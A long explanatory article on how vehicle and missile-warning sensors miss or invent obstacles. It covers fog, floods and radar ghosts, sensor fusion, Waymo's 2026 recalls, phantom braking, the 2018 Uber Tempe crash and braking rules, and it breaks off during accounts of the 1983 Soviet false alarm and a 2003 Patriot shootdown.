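In the earlier fog example, the camera detected a car at 82 metres when visibility was 200 metres and at 41 metres when it was 100. The numbers are invented, so the exact match at 41 metres is a coincidence, but both sensors do lose range as fog thickens.

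A stronger laser helps much less in fog than in clear air. Ten times the energy would raise this lidar's range from 200 to 632 metres in clear air, but only from 41 to 60 metres in fog with 100-metre visibility. Eye-safety rules also limit how strong the pulse can be.

Weather also creates lidar points where there is no obstacle. Suppose a snowflake 5 metres away fills 1% of the beam and reflects 80% of that light, while a dark car 50 metres away fills the whole beam and reflects 10%. The snowflake's echo is eight times as strong as the car's because the snowflake is so much closer. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse, so software can ignore the snowflake's echo and keep the car's, which arrives later. Software can also delete isolated points, since falling snow produces scattered points and a car produces a cluster. But a distant pedestrian may produce only a few points, so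 a filter strict enough to remove all the snow will also remove some pedestrians, which is the same tradeoff as with the detection threshold.

Mud on the sensor's window blocks the beam, and a drop of water bends it. Either one affects the detection of everything in that direction, near or far. Makers fit wipers, heaters and jets of air or fluid to keep the window clear.

Smooth standing water reflects a slanting lidar pulse forwards, as a mirror would, so little of it comes back and the flood may appear as a hole in the point cloud. If the pulse bounces off the water, hits a wall and returns by the same route, the lidar places the wall below the road. A camera can often recognise water from its reflections and ripples, but neither lidar, cameras nor radar directly measure how deep it is. Software could estimate the depth from a map of road heights, because the road's height at the water's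 edge gives the level of the surface, but waves and a sloping road would make the estimate rough.

### What radar adds

Car radar uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so the waves pass them almost unaffected, but raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size and weaken the signal. In heavy rain the wave loses about 10 decibels per kilometre, so an echo from 100 metres away loses a little over a third of its strength. By comparison, a lidar echo from the same distance loses 98% when fog cuts visibility to 200 metres.

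Radar's long wavelength blurs its picture. The smallest angle that a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For a wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 4 metres at a distance of 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane. In fog, such a radar may detect a stopped car well before the other sensors do, but its resolution may be too coarse to show whether the car is in the robotaxi's lane or the next one.

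Radar also produces ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there. One common kind occurs when the wave reflects off the vehicle ahead, then off the front of the radar's own car, then off the vehicle ahead again before returning to the radar. If the vehicle is 40 metres ahead, the radar reports a second one at 80 metres, with twice the relative speed. The ghost appears in frame after frame and moves smoothly, so requiring several detections in a row does not remove it. The camera and lidar can rule it out in clear weather by showing that the road at 80 metres is empty, but in thick fog they cannot see that far.

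### When sensors disagree

In late fusion, a program combines the lists of objects detected by each sensor. The sensors sit at different points on the car and take measurements at different times, so the program first converts every detection to common coordinates and a common time. It then pairs detections that are close enough to be the same object.

The vehicle's software averages each pair of position measurements, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose a camera places a car 66 metres ahead with a typical error of 6 metres, and a radar places it 60 metres ahead with a typical error of half a metre. A standard method weights each measurement by one over the square of its error, which gives the radar 144 times the camera's weight and a combined distance of 60.04 metres. The camera would get most of the weight for the car's sideways position, which it measures more precisely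 than the radar does.

Unpaired detections are harder, because the program has to decide whether the object exists. Suppose that in clear air the camera and the lidar each detect 95% of real cars and report a car in 1% of cases where there is none. Suppose the radar detects 90% in any weather, with false detections in 5% of cases, and that the radar alone reports a car. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, says how far each report should change the odds that the car is real:

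- The radar's detection multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18.
- Each missing detection, from the camera and from the lidar, multiplies them by 5/99, or about one twentieth.

Together, the three reports cut the odds that the car is real by a factor of about 22. If the program starts from a probability of 50%, it ends at 4% and treats the car as a false detection.

If fog cuts the detection rates of the camera and the lidar to 30% each, a missing detection is only weak evidence that no car is there, because each sensor would probably have missed a real one. Each missing detection multiplies the odds of a car by only 70/99, so the three reports together raise the odds ninefold, and the probability becomes 90%. Given the same reports, the car should drive on in clear air but brake in fog. A program that applies the clear-air figures in fog will dismiss a real car, so sensor fusion depends on detecting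 degradation, just as a camera-only system does.

Many newer systems learn from recorded drives how much weight to give each sensor, instead of using fixed formulas, and most recorded drives take place in good weather. This may be why the five camera-radar designs described earlier kept relying on camera images even after researchers had damaged the images. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, but extreme weather was still too rare in it for training. The researchers therefore designed their program to give more weight to whichever sensor's data contained more information in each part of the scene, so that a blank grey patch of image would count for little.

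*L4DR* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines lidar with a newer type of radar that also measures height. The program uses the radar data to help remove false lidar points, then adjusts how much each sensor contributes. The researchers added several levels of simulated fog to recordings from the Dutch city of Delft and measured average precision, a score that falls with both misses and false detections. The combined system scored up to 20% higher than lidar alone. It also did better on K-Radar, a South Korean dataset recorded partly in real fog, rain and snow. The K-Radar result probably matters more, because simulated fog leaves the sensor window clean. Neither result gives a miss rate for a whole car, which would also have cameras and combine detections over many frames.

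### Why three sensors can protect little better than two

Engineers sometimes multiply the miss rates of separate sensors to estimate how often all of them miss the same object. This estimate is too low when the sensors fail in the same weather. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of cars in clear air and 60% in fog, and that fog is present 5% of the time. On average, each misses about 4%. Multiplying the averages suggests that both miss the same car 0.16% of the time, or one car in 640. But nearly all the shared misses happen in fog, where both sensors miss the same car 36% of the time. The true figure is 1.8%, or one car in 55, more than eleven times the estimate.

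| Sensors | Cars that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 1.8% |
| Camera, lidar and a third sensor that also misses 60% in fog | 1.1% |
| Camera, lidar and a radar that misses 10% in all weather | 0.18% |

The radar is the worst of these sensors on average, but adding it cuts the joint misses tenfold because fog does not affect it. Adding the third light-based sensor cuts them by less than half. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the calculation treats sensor failures as independent within a given type of weather, whereas patchy or unusually thick fog affects the camera and the lidar at the same time.

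The 13 cameras and four lidars on a Waymo car protect it well against a broken camera or a dirty sensor window. Fog, however, tends to degrade them all at once, leaving the six radars as the backup. A radar with a 4-metre blur cannot do everything the cameras and lidars do, so a car that has lost both to fog usually has to slow down a lot or stop.

In April 2023 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that five driverless Waymo cars had stopped in dense fog and blocked a residential street. The cars apparently detected that visibility was too poor, which the Tesla system under investigation failed to do, but other drivers may see a car stopped in fog too late to avoid it.

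### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. TTNews places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars capable of driverless operation. It said the defect was that a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water.

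This was mainly a failure of judgement, because the car had detected the flood. But it had to decide what to do without knowing how deep the water was. Stopping for every large puddle on a fast road risks a collision from behind, while driving into a flood can make the car lose control. If driving into deep water does 50 times as much harm as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 2%. A better estimate of depth would reduce both errors, so the lack of a depth measurement probably contributed to the failure.

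On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted operations at times and in areas with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. This narrowed the operating conditions but left changes to the car's own decision-making for later. In its reply to the recall report, NHTSA recorded that the permanent remedy was still under development.

Such restrictions rely on forecasts, and regional forecasts don't predict which junctions will flood. On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But one car blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled on a different street, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.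 *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes traffic jams to several cars that could not get through.

These incidents are hard to classify. A car that stops at the edge of deep water has sensed and judged the danger correctly, even if it holds up traffic, while one that stalls in the water has missed or misjudged the danger. The April recall may not have covered either case, because it concerned faster roads.

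Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. On Sunday 22 November, it announced that it would stop Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day, citing official safety advice and forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The mayor had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel. Pausing service removes the risk of a robotaxi driving into a flood, but it also leaves passengers without the service when conditions are hardest for it.

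### Closed lanes and the recalls of November 2026

Waymo filed two more recalls, both unrelated to weather, on 19 November 2026. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and the other covers junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In six cases in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In the other seven, all in the Bay Area on 18 May, they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software on all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June to address both possible causes.

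After the update, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to the new recall documents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came after a further update on 6 November, which Waymo intended to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

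On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entries into active construction zones, including one by three cars on Highway 101, and an incident on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. The company says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent fix.

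Some of these failures happened between sensing and deciding, when the software interpreted the sensor data. A car that passes between two cones has probably detected each cone as an object, but its software may not have recognised that a row of cones closes a lane. In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the closure signs, although the report mentions nothing that would have hidden them. In these cases the software seems to have misread clear signals, and a better lidar would do little to help. Where the software recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding another hazard, the failure was one of judgement. The attempt to overtake the police was most likely also a failure of judgement.

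The recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. No sensor can see through the obstruction, but software can keep an instruction in force while the officer is out of sight, just as a good tracker keeps a record of a car that passes behind a lorry. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

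### How much of the safety record comes from bad weather?

These incidents should be weighed against Waymo's overall driving record. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also found 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

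Outside researchers, using less data, have also found that Waymo's driverless cars have a lower crash rate than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or about 1.3 per million miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

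The totals do not separate wet miles from dry ones, but Waymo publishes the distance driven in each city:

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 34% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 30% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 25% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 8% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 3% |

About 89% of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, which are fairly dry, and snow is rare or absent in all five areas. Rain falls on roughly 30 to 35 days a year in Phoenix and Los Angeles, about 70 in San Francisco, about 85 in Austin and about 115 in Atlanta, which averages about 50 days when weighted by mileage. If it rains for a quarter of each of those days, and Waymo drives as much in rain as at other times, around 3% to 4% of its miles were in rain. That would be some 9 million miles, most of them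 probably in light rain. San Francisco's fog would add more bad-weather driving, but the amount can't be estimated from the city totals.

The nine million miles in rain are too small a share of the total to have much effect on the overall reduction in injury crashes, so that figure can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in rain. At the human benchmark rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, those miles would produce about 34 crashes. If 34 of Waymo's 185 crashes had happened in rain, its cars would have been no safer than human drivers in those conditions, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. The cars may well be much safer than people in rain too, since they do not speed or drive drunk in any weather.

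Staying off the road in storms while people keep driving probably explains little of Waymo's good safety record. If the storms that stop Waymo account for 1% of human driving, and people crash twice as often in them, leaving those crashes out of the human benchmark would reduce Waymo's advantage by less than half a percentage point. Its choice of roads may matter more. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), although the benchmark is meant to allow for this by using human crash rates from the same areas.

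Waymo's low crash rate is good evidence about ordinary driving in mostly dry cities, but weak evidence about driving in heavy rain, thick fog or snow. More miles in the same cities would do little to strengthen the evidence about bad weather while Waymo parks its cars during the worst storms. Breaking down both miles and crashes by rainfall and visibility would help much more.

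## False obstacles on the road: needless braking and the 2018 Uber crash

In most of the incidents described so far, a car failed to detect something or misjudged it. False detections can also cause crashes, because a driver may rear-end a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there. Engineers guard against this by making the software wait for more evidence before it brakes. In March 2018, an Uber test car with such a precaution killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

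### Why cars brake for nothing

Drivers call it phantom braking, and they often blame overhead signs, oncoming lorries and shadows.

Older car radars cannot distinguish overhead signs from stopped cars because they do not measure height. The difference shows only when the car is close enough for the sign to leave the top of the radar beam. If the beam extends 5 degrees upwards and the sign hangs 5 metres above the radar, this happens 57 metres away. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 64 metres to stop, so the software has to decide whether to brake before the sign leaves the beam.

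Software can correctly detect an oncoming lorry but falsely predict a collision with it. Suppose a car driving on the right enters a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the centres of the two lanes are 3.5 metres apart, an oncoming lorry is directly ahead of the car when it is 59 metres away. If both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second, software that projects their paths as straight lines will predict a collision in 1.2 seconds. To avoid this, the software must estimate the curve of the road, which is harder when the lane markings are worn.

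In a camera image, the shadow of a bridge resembles the back of a dark vehicle because it forms a dark band with sharp edges across the lane. Software can tell them apart by comparing successive frames, since a flat shadow changes shape differently from an upright object as the car approaches, but the comparison takes time.

The danger to the car behind depends on how long the braking lasts. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 metres apart at 30 metres per second, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 7 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its speed, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. If it brakes to a standstill, the second car hits it, because the second driver would have needed a gap of 45 metres to stop in time.

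### Complaints about Teslas and Hondas

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE22-002 into needless braking in Teslas on 16 February 2022. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints, with no reported crashes or injuries, among an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Many of the owners feared being hit from behind on a freeway, according to WHYY's *Tesla faces another US investigation*, and some cars braked repeatedly during a single drive.

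By 4 May the count had risen to 758, as NHTSA (2022) told Tesla in a letter. That is about one complaint for every 550 cars. The count more than doubled in 11 weeks, probably in part because news of the investigation prompted other owners to complain. It is a poor measure of how often the cars braked needlessly, since most drivers never write to a regulator and one who does may have experienced it dozens of times.

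NHTSA (2024) wrote to Tesla in May 2024 asking for the speed, deceleration and "target detected" in each braking event. The target data could show whether signs, lorries, shadows or something else had triggered the braking. NHTSA also asked for the history of software and hardware versions from May 2021, when Tesla stopped fitting forward radar. Comparing cars built before and after that change could test Musk's argument that radar added confusion, but the public letters contain no such comparison.

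In a further letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (8 July 2024), NHTSA asked how hard and how long the car had braked in each of 148 video clips that an earlier review, apparently Tesla's own, had classed as false slowdowns. The letter appears to be the latest public document in the case. It is unclear whether the evaluation was still active in December 2026.

Other carmakers have had similar trouble. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) cites a U.S. investigation of braking problems in 3 million Hondas. Honda's systems of that period generally combined a camera with radar, so the lack of radar cannot be the only cause of needless braking.

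### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 72 km/h (45 mph) along a dry, lit street in Tempe. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental driving system that used one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

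The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system recorded. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
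| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
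| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph). The system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and it tracked her until the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

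The software used each object's label to predict where it would go. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A correct label would have helped only if it had lasted. The software did not assume that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, but it could predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously.

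An example with invented numbers shows how much information each restart can destroy. Suppose a lidar measures a person's position ten times a second with a typical error of 0.2 metres, and she is walking at 1.5 metres per second. Two successive measurements give her speed with an error of about 2.8 metres per second, too large to show whether she is moving. Fitting a line through a full second of measurements cuts the error to about 0.2 metres per second. If the label changes every few tenths of a second, tracking restarts before the software has a full second of measurements, so the track is noisy even when every position measurement is good.

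In Tempe the software recognised the danger only after the woman had reached the car's lane, although it could have predicted from her movement that she would enter it. At 4.2 seconds before impact, after a second of lidar tracking, the car was about 80 metres away. Braking then at 2.5 metres per second squared, which passengers would have found firm but not alarming, would have stopped it in time.

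### Action suppression

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system gave no alert that suppression had begun. Uber told the NTSB it worried that false alarms would make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

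Uber had reason to worry about traffic behind its cars. Since September 2016, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not give the causes, so needless braking may not have contributed, but each extra hard stop would have increased the risk of a rear-end collision.

Uber's definition of an emergency made the delay more harmful. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as those limits allowed, but only if that would avoid the collision. If an obstacle stays in the way, waiting a second increases the braking needed. So the car could brake that hard only if the hazard had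 eased during the delay, perhaps because a pedestrian had walked nearly clear or because the first estimate was wrong. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact.

This rule removed some false alarms but also turned correct detections into misses. The software had recognised a real hazard, but by the time it responded it could do almost nothing.

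The software's failure to predict the woman's path during the four seconds before suppression began was probably a larger failure in Tempe than the delay itself. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when suppression began. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because the braking would still have been building up. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed (20 metres per second squared each second), the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, which pedestrians survive much more often.

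### What the Board found

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, enough to avoid the crash.

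The Board also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and having no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators. The Board also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

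Uber could justify the braking delay from action suppression only if someone else was ready to brake. But people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, as the Board noted. Uber made the operator the main protection in emergencies, when a distracted operator would have the least time to regain attention.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation was optimistic because it assumed perfect sensors, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research,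 got broadly similar results with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

### Remedies and what they cost

Uber made several changes before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also moved its own radars to a different frequency and then left Volvo's emergency braking on.

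In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it ended suppression, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). At that speed a car can stop in about 9 metres, so its software can wait for close, clear measurements before braking. At 45 mph the car needs more than three times that distance, so the software has to decide from farther away, using less clear measurements.

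Each remedy can create new errors. Keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes works well if the object is the same, but if a person steps out from behind a parked van and the software joins the van's track to the person's, it will calculate a false speed. Allowing for pedestrians who cross anywhere gives the car many more possible collisions to consider. On a busy street, dozens of people stand near the kerb and almost none step out, so the car needs good evidence of movement to avoid braking for all of them.

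The car can instead brake lightly while the software checks the hazard. From 20 metres per second, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in 29 metres. If it waits a second first, it needs 49 metres. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared during that second, it needs 39 metres, and if the alarm is false it has lost only 11 km/h. Light braking therefore cuts the extra stopping distance by about half, and the brake lights give the driver behind an early warning. Frequent light braking would still annoy passengers, so better detection is still needed.

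### The false-activation tests in the American braking rule

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule, FMVSS 127, that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, published in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, includes two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary test cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

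The steel plate is a sensible choice because it is flat and harmless but can return a strong radar echo. But neither test includes an oncoming lorry, and the test conditions exclude overhead signs, bridges, rain, fog and driving into a low sun. The sensors must also be clean. A car can therefore pass without encountering most of the things that drivers blame for phantom braking.

The tests are also too short to measure the rate of needless braking. Each approach lasts about five seconds, so 100 runs total a little over eight minutes of driving. A car that braked needlessly at random, on average once every 2.8 hours as in the earlier example, would have about a 95% chance of passing all 100. The 0.25 g limit also allows milder errors. A car could brake at 0.24 g for a second, lose about 8 km/h and still pass.

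The tests for real hazards are much more demanding than the two false-activation tests. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at test speeds of up to 100 km/h, and a pedestrian dummy at up to 65 km/h, including in the dark. Carmakers can meet these requirements with better sensors and software, or by lowering the detection threshold and accepting more false braking. The second method is cheaper, and the false-activation tests do little to prevent it. With a few exceptions, carmakers are not allowed to give drivers a switch to turn the braking off, so owners would have to put up with the false braking.

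Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, the parts maker Bosch and several trade groups argued that the strict tests would lead to more mistaken braking, Automotive News reported. These companies have an interest in a weaker rule, but the tradeoff they describe is real. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of their petitions and kept the September 2029 deadline for most makers (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

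On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the official register, although NHTSA headlined its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, as if the extension were settled. NHTSA said that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calling the extension "an unnecessary delay".

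The preliminary results give NHTSA some reason to doubt that makers can meet the 2029 deadline. They do not support the carmakers' prediction about phantom braking, because they concern collisions that the cars failed to avoid. To test that prediction, NHTSA would need to know how many times the same models brake needlessly per million kilometres on ordinary roads, and whether that rate rises when a maker adjusts its software to pass the collision tests.

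## Missiles that were not there: the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In air and missile defence, a false detection can lead a crew to fire on a friendly aircraft, while a missed detection can let a warhead through. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely detected American missiles, and the officer on duty rejected the alarm. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system indicated hostile missiles.

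### Sunlight at the edge of the Earth

The Soviet satellite system, Oko ("eye"), used infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles. A satellite directly above a missile has to pick out the exhaust against warm ground and sunlit cloud. Soviet designers avoided this problem by using elongated orbits that took the satellites almost 40,000 km from the Earth, from where the American missile fields lay near the edge of the Earth's disc. A missile that had climbed high enough then appeared against black space.

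From that height, the edge of Earth's visible disc is about 9,100 km along the surface from the point directly beneath the satellite, or 82 degrees of arc. A missile launched from a field 5 degrees inside that edge would appear against space after climbing about 24 km, which takes roughly a minute.

The slanting view also made thin cloud more visible. A line of sight that meets a cloud layer at 5 degrees passes through about eleven times as much cloud as a vertical one. High cloud that looks faint from above can therefore look bright from the side, especially when the satellite is facing partly towards the sun and the cloud scatters sunlight towards it. In *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, Hendrickx writes that the setting sun could easily blind satellites with this view, and blames it for the 1983 alarm. According to a press account by Sweeney, an investigation traced the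 alarm to sunlight reflected from cloud tops. A small bright patch near the edge of the Earth looks much like missile exhaust to an infrared detector.

### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel and software engineer, was the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow. He spent most of his time improving Oko's software, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Shortly after midnight, the system reported one launch from the United States, and then four more. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025) quotes Petrov's recollection of a howling siren and a red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it. By his account, the computer gave the alarm its highest reliability rating.

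The computer based that rating on the same satellite data as the alarm, so it was weaker evidence than it seemed. The four later launch reports added little evidence, because the same sunlight could have caused all of them.

Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, which was a good reason to doubt the alarm. To use invented numbers, if only one real attack in 100 began with five missiles or fewer, but 90 false alarms in 100 showed so few, then seeing so few would multiply the odds of a false alarm relative to a real attack by 90. The computer's rating apparently took no account of whether the attack made military sense. But Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a small real attack, such as an accidental launch.

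According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground-based radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Soviet designers had planned the satellites and radar as separate layers using different physical principles to avoid false alarms, but they never completed the radar network, according to Podvig (1994). The country therefore depended more on its satellites than the designers had intended.

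American officers had faced a similar alarm on 5 October 1960, when a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a missile attack. A radar measures distance by the time between a pulse and its echo, but an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, and the radar sends many more pulses in that time. The computer matches the echo to a recent pulse and calculates a much shorter distance. A radar that sends 30 pulses a second, for example, can correctly measure distances only up to 5,000 km, so it would place the moon, 384,000 km away, at 4,000 km, the remainder after dividing by 5,000. Officers at the American air-defence headquarters doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

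### How close the 1983 alarm came to causing a war

The false alarm and its physical cause are well established. The details of what happened in the command centre come largely from interviews Petrov gave years later. One semi-official Russian history places the alarm in July 1983, possibly by mistake. There is no good reason to doubt that Petrov reported the alarm as false, or that this took courage.

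The popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is much less certain. He had no authority to launch missiles. The system automatically passed such alarms up the chain of command, where at least three more levels would have assessed this one. Hendrickx thinks someone higher up could well have called off the alarm, and PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) also questions the popular version.

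Soviet nuclear planning makes an immediate launch even less likely. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In the 1980s it was preparing to launch while an attack was under way, but even then the leadership would apparently have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. A confirmed alarm would probably have led at most to a preliminary order that made retaliation possible.

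That order could still have been dangerous at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) warns that decisions on nuclear warnings have to be almost automatic because there is so little time, which leaves little or no chance to correct a false alarm. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. He told the BBC he believed any of his fellow officers would have confirmed it.

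### A Tornado that met the rules for a missile

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a ground radar, a control station and missile launchers. It fires only when an operator authorises the launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In the 2003 war, Patriot's job was to shoot down Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. How the system labeled a target could therefore determine whether a crew had permission to fire.

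At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), lists eight contributory factors.

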